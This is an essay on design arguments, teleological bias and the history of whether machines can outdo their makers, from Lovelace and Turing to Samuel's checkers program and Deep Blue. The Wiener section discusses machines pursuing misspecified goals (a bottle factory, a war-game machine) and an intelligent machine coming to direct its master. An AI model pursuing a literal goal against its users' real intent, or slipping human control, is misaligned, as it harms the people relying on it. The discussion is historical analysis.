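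Among other arguments, Darwin's critic pointed out that naturalists who find a flint arrowhead in a cave are certain that a person made it, yet believe that blind causes made an eagle's eye. The comparison leaves out reproduction. Eagles have offspring that resemble them, so small improvements can build up over generations. Flints don't reproduce, so a person is the only good explanation for the arrowhead.

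Hodge also imagined a steam-driven machine that picks out type at random. In a thousand years it might produce one sentence of the Bible, in another thousand years a second, and in ten thousand more the two might appear together in the right order. This is Balbus's argument about the scattered letters, except that Hodge's machine may keep a finished sentence. But nothing makes it keep half a sentence rather than gibberish. Darwin's theory needs the equivalent of half a sentence, such as a partly developed eye, to be useful, and the simple eyes of living animals suggest that a partly developed eye is.

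His complaint about Darwin's account of the eye was fairer. He said that every step in it was an arbitrary assumption: the layer of tissue, its transparency, the nerve beneath it, the constant variation in density and curvature, and the preservation of every favourable change. In 1874 this was a reasonable objection to a thought experiment. Nilsson and Pelger later replaced some of the assumptions with calculations, though they too started with the layers in place and assumed the variation.

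Paley had allowed that a watch might make other watches, but Hodge called a telescope that makes telescopes a contradiction. The telescope would have to select copper and zinc, fuse them into brass, and grind and polish the lenses, and he thought only a mind could do such work. Yet Paley's hen produces a chick with two working eyes without knowing how. Hodge avoided this problem by regarding life itself as a form of God's organising power, constantly at work. That reconciles the hen with his claim that such work requires a mind, but only by assuming that a mind directs the growth of every chick, which is as much in dispute as the claim itself.

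### Gray: selection needs no denial of design

Asa Gray, a botanist at Harvard, was both a Christian and one of Darwin's most important supporters in America. He agreed with Hodge that denying all design in nature amounts to atheism, but he didn't think natural selection required anyone to deny it. *Darwiniana* (1876) collects essays he had written on the subject since 1860, including "Natural Selection Not Inconsistent with Natural Theology".

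Gray compared species to machines. Once someone builds an improved engine, competition drives older ones out of use, except where they still suit a particular job, as the Newcomen steam engine suited pumping out coal pits. Competition explains why the better engine spreads but not where the improvement came from. Darwin admitted that he was "profoundly ignorant" of the causes of variation. Gray proposed that variation had been led along beneficial lines, as people lead a stream to irrigate land.

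Darwin replied in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868) by asking whether God had arranged for the pigeon's crop and tail feathers to vary so that breeders could produce pouters and fantails, or for dogs to vary so that people could have an animal fierce enough to pin down a bull for sport. If not, Darwin saw no reason to think that God had guided the variations behind natural species, since the variations in wild and domestic animals were alike in kind and came from the same general laws. He also described an architect who builds a house from stones that have fallen from a cliff, using wedge-shaped ones for the arches and flat ones for the roof. Natural causes had shaped the stones without regard to their use in the house.

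This makes guided variation look unnecessary without proving it false. Gray could answer that God foresaw the breeders as well, or guided only some variations. A believer could also give up guided variation and hold that God chose laws of nature that would lead to eyes without further help. Wallace took roughly this view of plants and animals, but he thought only a superior intelligence could explain human beings. Darwin's theory is compatible with all of these positions because it describes how eyes arise from reproducing animals and doesn't address whether anyone intended the whole arrangement.

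Believing in a designer on these terms is different from inferring one from the eye. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that we would expect it more if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. For the eye, what matters is the ratio

P(eye, if a mind designed it) ÷ P(eye, if no mind did)

An eye is evidence for a designer only to the extent that eyes are more likely with a designer than without one. Paley thought an eye had almost no chance of arising without a designer, so he considered it very strong evidence. Natural selection makes that chance much larger. If animals with light-sensitive patches would probably evolve eyes whether or not anybody intended it, eyes are nearly as likely without a designer as with one, and finding an eye is little evidence either way.

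Gray held that natural selection left the case for design where it had been. One might defend him by pointing out that I-beams and arches have designers however the builder gets the materials, but we know about builders independently, whereas in nature the adaptation was supposed to be the evidence for a designer. God could still have begun the process, as Gray believed, but the reasons for believing in him have to come from somewhere else. Hodge suggested one. He argued that design fills the whole universe, and gave the example of water, which expands as it freezes and so helps to keep much of the earth habitable. This argument survives Darwin because natural selection doesn't explain the properties of water, but it is no longer an argument from the intricacy of living things.

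### Why the maker claim seems obvious

Hodge called it self-evident that design implies a designer, and said that "no man can practically disbelieve it". Psychologists have since studied how readily people see purposes in nature. Young children do it freely, and may say that rocks are pointed so that animals can scratch themselves. Psychologists ask whether adults outgrow this habit or only learn to suppress it.

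Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether physical scientists, despite their training, still tend to explain nature by purpose. They asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge about 100 one-sentence explanations true or false. Some of these wrongly explained a natural fact by a purpose, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Half of the scientists had just over three seconds for each sentence, and the other half had no time limit. Those with no time limit accepted 15 percent of the false purpose explanations, while those under time pressure accepted 29 percent. College students and other adults accepted about half overall, and they also accepted more under time pressure.

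Hurried people make more mistakes of every kind, so the team included control sentences with clear right answers. The scientists remained highly accurate on those, which suggests that the time pressure did more than make them careless. The Psychologist reported that, in a second study, humanities academics accepted no more of the purpose explanations than the physical scientists did. Long education seems to reduce the tendency to accept such explanations, but training in science doesn't seem to reduce it further.

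These results bear only indirectly on the maker claim, because a person can agree that trees produce oxygen for animals without believing that anyone made trees. In a 2015 study in the journal *Cognition*, Elisa Järnefelt, Caitlin Canfield and Kelemen addressed it more directly by showing people pictures of natural things and asking whether some being had purposefully made them. Non-religious adults in North America and Finland, including members of atheist organisations, said yes more often when they had to answer quickly.

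Most of this research has been done in Western countries, where even people who reject the idea of a Creator grow up surrounded by it. Rottman and colleagues (2017) therefore studied people in China, reasoning that a bias rooted in human nature should also appear in a society with very different philosophical and religious traditions. They regard the bias as a resilient feature of the human mind. Other psychologists doubt that the test sentences measure what Kelemen's team thinks they do. In a 2013 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin argued that people who accept such sentences may be thinking about how living things depend on one another, with no designer in mind. Trees do produce the oxygen that animals breathe, and someone with three seconds to answer may be agreeing to that. The objection is weaker against the 2015 study, which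 asked directly about a maker.

The effect is also easy to exaggerate. Even in a hurry, the scientists rejected about seven in ten of the unwarranted explanations, which hardly fits Hodge's statement that nobody can disbelieve in design. The experiments do weaken the appeal to the maker claim's obviousness, because people disposed to see purposes in nature before they have had time to think would find the claim just as obvious if it were false. But they don't refute the claim, since a quick and widespread habit of mind can still lead to true beliefs.

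## Whether a machine can outdo its maker, 1836 to 1960

People who argued about machines asked whether a machine could do without a mind what people do by thinking, and whether it could do it better than its maker. A fraudulent machine was one of the first to prompt these questions.

Around 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built a life-sized figure that played chess and usually won. It wore Turkish dress and sat at a cabinet full of clockwork. By the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel owned it and was exhibiting it in the United States. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe tried to prove that a person was controlling it.

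### Poe's proof

Poe compared the automaton with a calculating machine designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage. In a calculation, he wrote, each step determines the next, from the data to the answer, and he could easily imagine a mechanism going through those steps without a mind. But in chess, no move has to follow from the one before. Different onlookers would advise different moves, and the further the game goes, the less certain the next move becomes. Even if the automaton's own moves were fixed in advance, the opponent's free choices would upset them. Poe concluded that the automaton was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else". He thought he could prove this a priori, without looking inside the cabinet.

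Poe was right that the rules of chess leave the choice of move open, but a machine can have an extra rule that settles it. Suppose it always takes the most valuable piece it can, and otherwise makes the first legal move on a list. It would play badly, but each position would lead to exactly one move, as in arithmetic. The opponent's moves wouldn't interfere with this, because each would be new data. The machine only needs a way to use the result of one operation to select the next. Engineers now call this conditional branching, and History of Information notes that Babbage designed it into a later machine, the Analytical Engine. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built an electrical machine that, with no person hidden inside, could use a king and a rook to checkmate a human opponent's lone king.

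Poe also argued that Maelzel's chess player could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost, and a pure machine would win every game. This argument also fails, because a machine with a poor rule for choosing moves will lose often.

Poe had better evidence than either argument. Maelzel always opened the cabinet's doors in the same order, which would give a man inside time to move from one compartment to another. Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger, was never in sight during a performance, and the exhibitions had once stopped while he was ill. Poe was right that a man was hidden inside. He could also have argued, as Paley did about eyes, that nobody had ever seen a mere mechanism do such a thing. That argument would have been strong in 1836 but would have weakened as machines improved. Poe wanted a proof that no later machine could overturn, which required the performer claim to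 be true of chess.

### Lovelace on what an engine can originate

The Analytical Engine, which Babbage never completed, would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of it in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine* (1843) and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

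People often take Lovelace's remark to mean that a machine can only give back what its maker already knows. Her other notes show that she meant something narrower. She wrote that the engine could work out a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. In her example from astronomy, experts had calculated about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion. They disagreed about whether 14 of the numbers were positive or negative, and agreed exactly on only 101 of the rest. She thought the engine would eliminate the calculation errors behind most such disagreements.

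She also saw that a few instructions could make the engine do a lot of work. Solving ten equations of a certain kind takes 330 rounds of the same three operations, and the engine could do them all with three cards, used repeatedly. She wrote that we could even invent mathematical laws at random and have the engine work out results that we "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that this would be of much use.

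Lovelace thought the maker must understand the method but need not know the result. This is the maker claim applied to methods, and she made it about one particular engine. She left open whether somebody could build a machine that found a method nobody had given it.

### Turing's clerk

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing broke down the work of a human computer, a clerk who calculates by rule, into steps so small that none needs any thought. At each step, the clerk looks at a symbol on a square of paper. What the clerk does next depends only on that symbol and the clerk's "state of mind", and the number of possible symbols and states is limited. The clerk changes the symbol or moves to a neighbouring square, and enters the next state.

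To show that a "state of mind" need not involve understanding, Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step, forgets everything, and leaves a note explaining how to continue, so that the note replaces the state of mind.

A machine can follow such notes. The machine below adds two numbers written as rows of strokes with a blank square between them. It starts in state A on the leftmost stroke.

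| State | Symbol on the square | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | moves right | A |
| A | blank | writes a stroke and moves right | B |
| B | stroke | moves right | B |
| B | blank | moves left | C |
| C | stroke | erases it | stops |

To add 2 and 3, we give the machine two strokes, a blank and three strokes. It passes the first two strokes, fills the blank, passes the other three and reaches the empty square at the end. Then it steps back, erases one stroke and stops. This takes eight steps and leaves five strokes. The same five rules will add any two numbers, because filling the blank adds one extra stroke and the last rule removes it.

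No rule in the table mentions numbers or addition. Whoever wrote the table understood why it works, but the machine doesn't need to, and neither would a clerk following the notes. The example therefore counts against the performer claim but not against the maker claim.

Turing then described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and does what that machine would do. The builder of a universal machine need not understand the tasks it will perform, though somebody still has to supply the tables. Turing also proved that no machine can correctly determine, for every possible table, whether a machine following it will ever print a given symbol. A person can therefore know every rule a machine follows and still have no general method for predicting what it will eventually do.

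### Surprise and the child machine

Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If she meant that a machine can never surprise us, he said, she was wrong, because machines often surprised him. He attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

This is true, but surprise is poor evidence that a machine has more skill than its maker. By his own account, many of his surprises came from doing his calculations hastily, and a machine can surprise a person without doing anything clever.

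Turing's discussion of learning is a stronger reply. He estimated that about sixty people would have to write programs for fifty years to give a machine everything it needed to pass for a human in conversation. As a quicker method, he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened the machine's structure to what an animal inherits, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because the experimenter could think about which changes to try.

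Turing also expected the teacher of such a machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. If so, the machine would be following methods that nobody had known how to order it to perform. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so it could have imitated a learning machine if it had been big and fast enough. Lovelace's remark would then not hold even for the engine she was describing. In 1950 this was mostly a prediction. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he said his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

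### Ashby's chess player

In the 1940s Turing told Ashby in a letter that a computer could try out variations in its behaviour and accept or reject them in the way Ashby had described. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether such a process could enable a machine to outdo the person who built it.

He presented the problem in March 1952 at a Macy Foundation conference on cybernetics in New York. There he excluded machines that win by calculating further ahead than their designers can. If the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine may also look only three ahead, so it has to win by better strategy.

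Descartes's principle that a cause has at least as much reality as its effect suggests that a machine can't outdo its maker. The editor Roger Conant, in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an introduction to Ashby's papers on the subject, connects the problem with the design argument, which he writes relies on the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine can't show more design than its designer put into it. We can at least test this with a chess machine, because we know who designed it and how well the designer plays.

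Suppose the designer knows the rules of chess but plays badly, and gives the machine a strategy and a source of random changes to it. The machine plays many games, keeps the changes that lead to more wins, and drops the rest. In time its strategy may be better than any the designer could have written.

Two engineers at the conference, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that noise adds no information. A random source knows nothing about chess, so it seems unable to supply what the designer lacks. (The mathematician William Dembski later raised a related objection to natural selection.)

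They were right about the noise, but in Ashby's scheme the noise only supplies things to try, and the knowledge of what works comes from the games. If a game can end only in a win or a loss, its result carries at most one bit, so 1,000 games can give the machine up to 1,000 bits of information about which strategies win. The designer didn't need to know any of this information. The noise isn't essential, since a machine that worked through a list of possible changes in order would also get the results of its games. Without a record of those results, a machine would never improve, however much noise it had.

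Ashby illustrated the difference in his 1956 paper with a child who scribbles symbols at random. Selecting a short equation of 13 symbols, each from 50 possibilities, takes about 73 bits. The child might write a true equation by chance, but would just as readily write a false one. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as a code, any such equation appears in every cubic centimetre of air more than a hundred thousand times a second. He wrote that a child who learns some mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false equations.

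Conant concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its human designer together with the environment that sends it information. A follower of Descartes could accept this by counting the games as part of the total cause, but then the result could have been produced without anyone understanding it, as with Hume's shipbuilder.

### How a small choice can trigger a large one

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby answered the objection that a device can make only the selections its designer built into it, and so can do no more than its designer. He thought medieval engineers must have reasoned the same way about strength. They knew levers, cogs and pulleys, and no machine of that kind gives out more work than its operator puts in. Yet a man shovelling coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because the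 energy that drives the wheels comes from the burning coal.

Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. A company's directors appoint a personnel manager, who chooses the rest of the staff. In Ashby's example of the plumber, the caller's one-bit choice between two names triggers the secretary's 15.6-bit selection from the telephone directory.

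The secretary can do this because she can read and somebody put the directory in alphabetical order. So the example shows only that the person who starts a selection doesn't have to do all of it. To show that a mechanism could do the rest without understanding anything, Ashby described the homeostat, a machine he had built in the 1940s.

The homeostat had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and the movement of each needle affected the others. Ashby wanted all four needles to settle in the middle. Whenever they failed to, a switching mechanism changed the connections, taking the new settings from a table of random numbers. About 300,000 combinations were available, so selecting a particular one would take about 18 bits of information. Ashby had arranged for the machine to keep changing combinations until the needles settled, without working out himself which ones would succeed.

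He hoped that larger machines of this type would solve social and economic problems. People might ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for an organisation that met those conditions. Writing the list is much easier than finding the organisation, and the design depends on that difference. The designer has to recognise success, or build something that detects it, but need not know how to achieve it. In chess, for example, the rules already define success, and a beginner can recognise checkmate.

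Ashby called this amplifying intelligence because he thought getting an answer always comes down to appropriate selection. He declined to discuss what intelligence "really" is. If he was right about selection, a machine can find solutions that its maker could not. That would contradict the claim that a machine cannot outdo its maker, but the homeostat gives no reason to think the machine would understand its solutions.

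### When the parts can be chosen separately

A search that can find the answer may still take too long. Ashby imagined a chess position with ten men on each side and six possible moves for each man. He estimated that finding the best two moves for each player would take nearly a billion billion years at a million positions a second. He seems to have multiplied as if all ten men moved at every turn. Only one does, so there are about 60 choices per turn and 60⁴, or roughly 13 million, sequences of four moves, which would take about 13 seconds to search at his speed. But he was right that the number of combinations grows very quickly, and his other example is sound.

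Imagine a problem with 1,000 parts and 100 possible settings for each. If we can test only complete combinations, there are

100^1,000 = 10^2,000

of them. If we can find the right setting for each part separately, we need at most

100 × 1,000 = 100,000

trials. At one trial a second, that takes a little over a day. It is the lock with the lamp again, on a larger scale.

The saving depends on two conditions. It must be possible to tell whether one part is right before all the others are, and the right setting for one part must not depend on the settings of the others. A light with a switch at each end of a staircase fails the second condition, because which position of one switch turns the light on depends on the position of the other.

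Real problems often fall between the extremes, and even a little dependence between parts makes the search much longer. The middle rows of this table extend Ashby's example to parts that we have to test in small groups.

| How we can test the 1,000 parts | Trials needed at most | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| In pairs | 5 million | 58 days |
| In groups of four | 25 billion | about 800 years |
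| Only all together | 10^2,000 | more than 10^1,992 years |

Ashby thought that most practical problems were of the easier kind. Many systems fall into parts that hardly affect one another, at least for a while, and in nature small changes usually have small effects. He believed that evolution would have been far slower otherwise. He thought chess was unusual because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position, so he warned that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain. He had less evidence for his optimism about society because, as he admitted, nobody had properly investigated how far social and economic systems can be divided in this way.

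### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who had written its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. It picked its move on the assumption that its opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. The score was a sum of features of the position, such as the difference in the number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Changing the weights could change which move the program made. Suppose a move wins a piece but leaves the program with two fewer moves to choose from next time. If a piece counts for 3 and each available move for 1, the net value is 3 − 2 = 1 and the program makes the move. If each available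 move counts for 2, the net value is 3 − 4 = −1 and the program avoids it.

Samuel didn't know the right weights. For many features he didn't even know whether having more of them was good or bad. He gave the program a list of 38 features that might matter, and it used 16 at a time. To learn, it compared two scores for the same position, one calculated directly and one based on looking several moves ahead. Looking ahead usually gives a better estimate, so when the scores differed, the program changed its weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. It also dropped features that seemed useless and tried others from the list.

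Two versions of the program played each other. One adjusted its weights throughout the game while the other kept its weights fixed. If the adjusting version did better, the other copied its weights. If the adjusting version lost too often, the program made a drastic change to escape a possible dead end. In one series of games, many of the features started with the wrong sign, so the program counted bad features as good or good ones as bad. It had detected these errors after 13 or 14 games.

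After about 20 games of an earlier series, fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". It played the middle of the game well but opened weakly, and after 28 games it still couldn't win one standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel was not an expert player, so outplaying him was not a great feat. But the claim that a machine can't outdo its maker applies to weak makers too. The program had found a better way of weighing positions than Samuel could have given it, which Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could not do.

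Samuel had still supplied a good deal. He chose the features, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He couldn't program some of the ideas that expert players use. He also fixed one sign, which told the program that having more pieces than its opponent is good. If that sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. Samuel described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

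### Wiener and Samuel in Science

In May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that existing programs had refuted the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", he wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, and this could make them both effective and dangerous. His main example was the checkers program, which by his account could, after 10 to 20 hours, beat the person who had programmed it. People who had played such machines told him that the machines were original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy.

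Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

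He could say this even though his program had learned to beat him, because a machine's skill and its intentions are different things. For the same reason, the two men disagree less than they seem to.

Samuel's sentence "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it means only that everything the machine does follows from its program and the data it receives. But those data include the results of the games, so the machine can still become better than its programmer. The belief that Wiener was attacking depends on a stronger claim, that the programmer must already have the skill. Samuel's own program is a counterexample to that claim, because he didn't have the weights and so can't have put them in.

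Samuel's program supports his view about intentions. He set winning as its goal, and hours of play never gave it another. Lesser goals, such as controlling more of the board, counted only as far as they helped it win.

Wiener's best examples assume the same thing. He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points even though the country is destroyed. Both machines do exactly what somebody asked for and have no will of their own, but the person asked for the wrong thing. Wiener added that fast machines might do the damage before anyone understood what they were doing. He urged people to be sure that the purpose they put into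 a machine is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel was right that the purpose came from the programmer, but this was a weak answer to Wiener's warning. A programmer may fail to write down the purpose they meant, and a machine more skilled than its maker can pursue the written purpose in ways the maker didn't foresee.

Wiener and Samuel did disagree about how much control this leaves people. Wiener thought that complete obedience and complete intelligence can't go together. He compared intelligent machines to a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who must often have ended up directing his master. This goes further than the bottle factory example, because a philosopher has aims of his own. Samuel never accepted the comparison. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as almost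 paranoid and said that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view, which the bottle factory fits very well, that machines threaten us only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

In his remark about magic, Samuel assumed that a machine's intentions must come from somebody who already had intentions, much as Aquinas thought an arrow needs an archer. If that holds for everything, human intentions need an earlier source too. Darwin's theory explains how animals could come to pursue food and safety without anyone having intended it, since those that did so left more offspring. Samuel would presumably have replied that people have wills and machines do not. That may be true, but the checkers program's failure to acquire aims that nobody gave it doesn't show that no machine ever could.

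### Creators and their creatures

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener asked whether a creator can play "a significant game with his own creature". God and the Devil contend for human souls in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, and in orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, God made the Devil. Wiener argued that the Devil would be a fool to play against an all-powerful, all-knowing God, so if the contest is real, God must be less than omnipotent.

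Wiener used Samuel's checkers program to show that the inventor of a game-playing machine, a creator of a limited kind, can lose to it. After a day or so of learning, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a long time, until he studied and practised a little more and was able to beat it. Wiener admitted that Samuel had in a sense built all the machine's intelligence into it, but Samuel had not foreseen all of its new habits. If he had, he should have won easily.

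This last inference doesn't follow, because Samuel could have fully understood how the program played and still lost to it, since it could examine more positions than he could. Ashby had excluded machines that win by calculation for just this reason. The weights are better evidence, because Samuel said in advance that he didn't know what they should be.

*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) takes one implication of Wiener's book to be that people who make learning machines become equivalent to God. Wiener was more cautious. He spoke of limited creators, and he thought words like "omniscience" expressed reverence more than they described anything. His example doesn't apply to an all-knowing designer, who would have known the right weights before the first game.

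## Early AI and the belief that experts must be imitated

Samuel's program learned to beat him at checkers without thinking about the game the way people do. Many researchers of his generation doubted that this would work for harder tasks. They thought a machine would have to work the way an expert does, or at least know what the expert knows, to play chess like a master or translate as well as a human translator. Programs went on to beat the best human players at chess, and later at Go, by methods no person could use. Knowledge of the world did matter in translation as much as the sceptics had said, but nobody had to write it down for the machine.

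### Shannon's two kinds of search

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory, compared two ways for a computer to choose a move. In both, the computer looks ahead, scores positions and allows for the opponent's best reply, as Samuel's program later did. Shannon's scoring formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for features such as weak pawns.

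A chess program of Shannon's "type A" examines every legal move to a fixed depth, while a "type B" program examines only the moves that look promising and follows each line until the position is quiet enough to score sensibly.

Shannon expected type A programs to be slow and weak. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. A machine examining all of them at a millionth of a second per position would need more than 16 minutes for every move. Human masters examine far fewer positions. In one of the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's experiments, a master thinking aloud while choosing a move considered 44 positions in all. If so few positions can be enough, it is natural to conclude that the skill lies in knowing which ones to examine.

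Shannon thought a chess machine should play differently from a master. Computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should rely more on "brutal calculation" than people do, with some selection of which moves to examine. He wrote that he was not proposing to design the strategy "in our own image". Norbert Wiener had been more hopeful about calculation alone, suggesting in *Cybernetics* (1948) that a machine looking only two or three moves ahead might play as well as most people.

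People generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking. Shannon wrote that if a machine played well, we would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanised or restrict what we mean by "thinking".

### Chess as the core of intellect

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who created some of the first AI programs, wrote in a 1958 paper that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of old AI forecasts, quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the field's founders commonly believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

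The belief that experts must be imitated rested on a doubtful inference. People who play chess well do it by thinking, but it doesn't follow that anything that plays well must think, let alone think as people do.

Newell and Simon had a good reason to imitate people, since they wanted to understand them. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) called for a theory that would identify the processes people use to solve problems and predict how well they will do. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes Newell's whole career as the pursuit of one issue, the nature of the human mind. For that purpose, a program that wins by inhuman means is a failure. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

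But Simon also made forecasts about performance that are easy to test. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, compared such forecasts with results. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Their Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs using rules of thumb modelled on human reasoning, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that replaced the rules of thumb with a mechanical procedure suited to formulas of this type, and it proved all 52 in less than five minutes. This is an early case of a machine doing better because its designer did not try to make it reason like a person.

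Dreyfus mentioned Wang's result in a parenthesis and went on to argue that people play chess and understand sentences using abilities no digital computer could have, such as a vague background awareness of what matters in a position. He wrote that progress on tasks that need these abilities would have to wait for a different sort of machine, and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. So Dreyfus, a harsh critic of the field, agreed with its enthusiasts that high skill would take something like human intelligence, but they disagreed about whether a computer could have it. He was right that no program of 1965 played even decent amateur chess, though two years later he lost a game to Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack.

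### How deep search won

Shannon and most early programmers preferred selective programs. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, these remained the most popular kind until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made exhaustive search stronger.

The most important of those algorithms is alpha-beta search, which several people discovered independently. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds that one reply would win its queen. It can reject the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta gets the same answer from about 54,000.

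Unlike Shannon's selection, the saving doesn't reduce accuracy. A selective program discards moves that look bad, but some of the strongest moves in chess, such as a queen sacrifice, look bad until you see what comes next. Shannon had warned about this, and programmers found it very hard to write rules that discarded the bad moves and kept the sacrifices. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, whose selective program had already won several American computer championships, gave up on selection and wrote a program that searched every move.

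Chess programs grew steadily stronger as they searched deeper. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had copies of his program Belle play one another at different search depths. Each extra half-move (one move by one side) added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about three points out of four against the shallower copy.

Opinion changed more slowly than the programs did. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. In 1984, a panel of experts still could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. By 1989, two chess machines from Carnegie Mellon University had each beaten a grandmaster.

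### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought programs might someday do so, but that they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. Asked to play, one may answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

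In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It could examine 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess.

Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, gave two opposite explanations of the result. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan put it down to brute calculation. Simon, writing with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata forty years after his own forecast, put more weight on knowledge. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996 and had since become twice as fast. After pruning, it had to consider perhaps four or five moves in each position, so doubling its speed let it look only about half of one half-move further:

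log 2 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 0.46

Yet the grandmasters who watched said that its play had changed in kind and now varied with the type of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better scoring of positions, and an ability to recognise patterns and adjust the scoring to suit them. For example, a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

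They were inferring this from the games, but they were largely right. The Deep Blue team reported in 2002 that the machine's scoring function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and that they had set many of the values by hand with help from grandmasters. The argument explains Deep Blue's improvement between the matches better than it explains why the machine was so strong to begin with, because those 8,000 features would not have been enough to challenge Kasparov without the machine's speed.

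Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote between Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov that the program "knows astonishingly little about chess". In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he pointed out that it couldn't say whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one, or even what checkmate is. Simon and Munakata found plenty of knowledge in Deep Blue because they counted anything in the program that improved its moves, whereas Davis was asking for comprehension, which it almost entirely lacked. Davis thought Hofstadter had still been right about something deeper, since Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch despite that ability.

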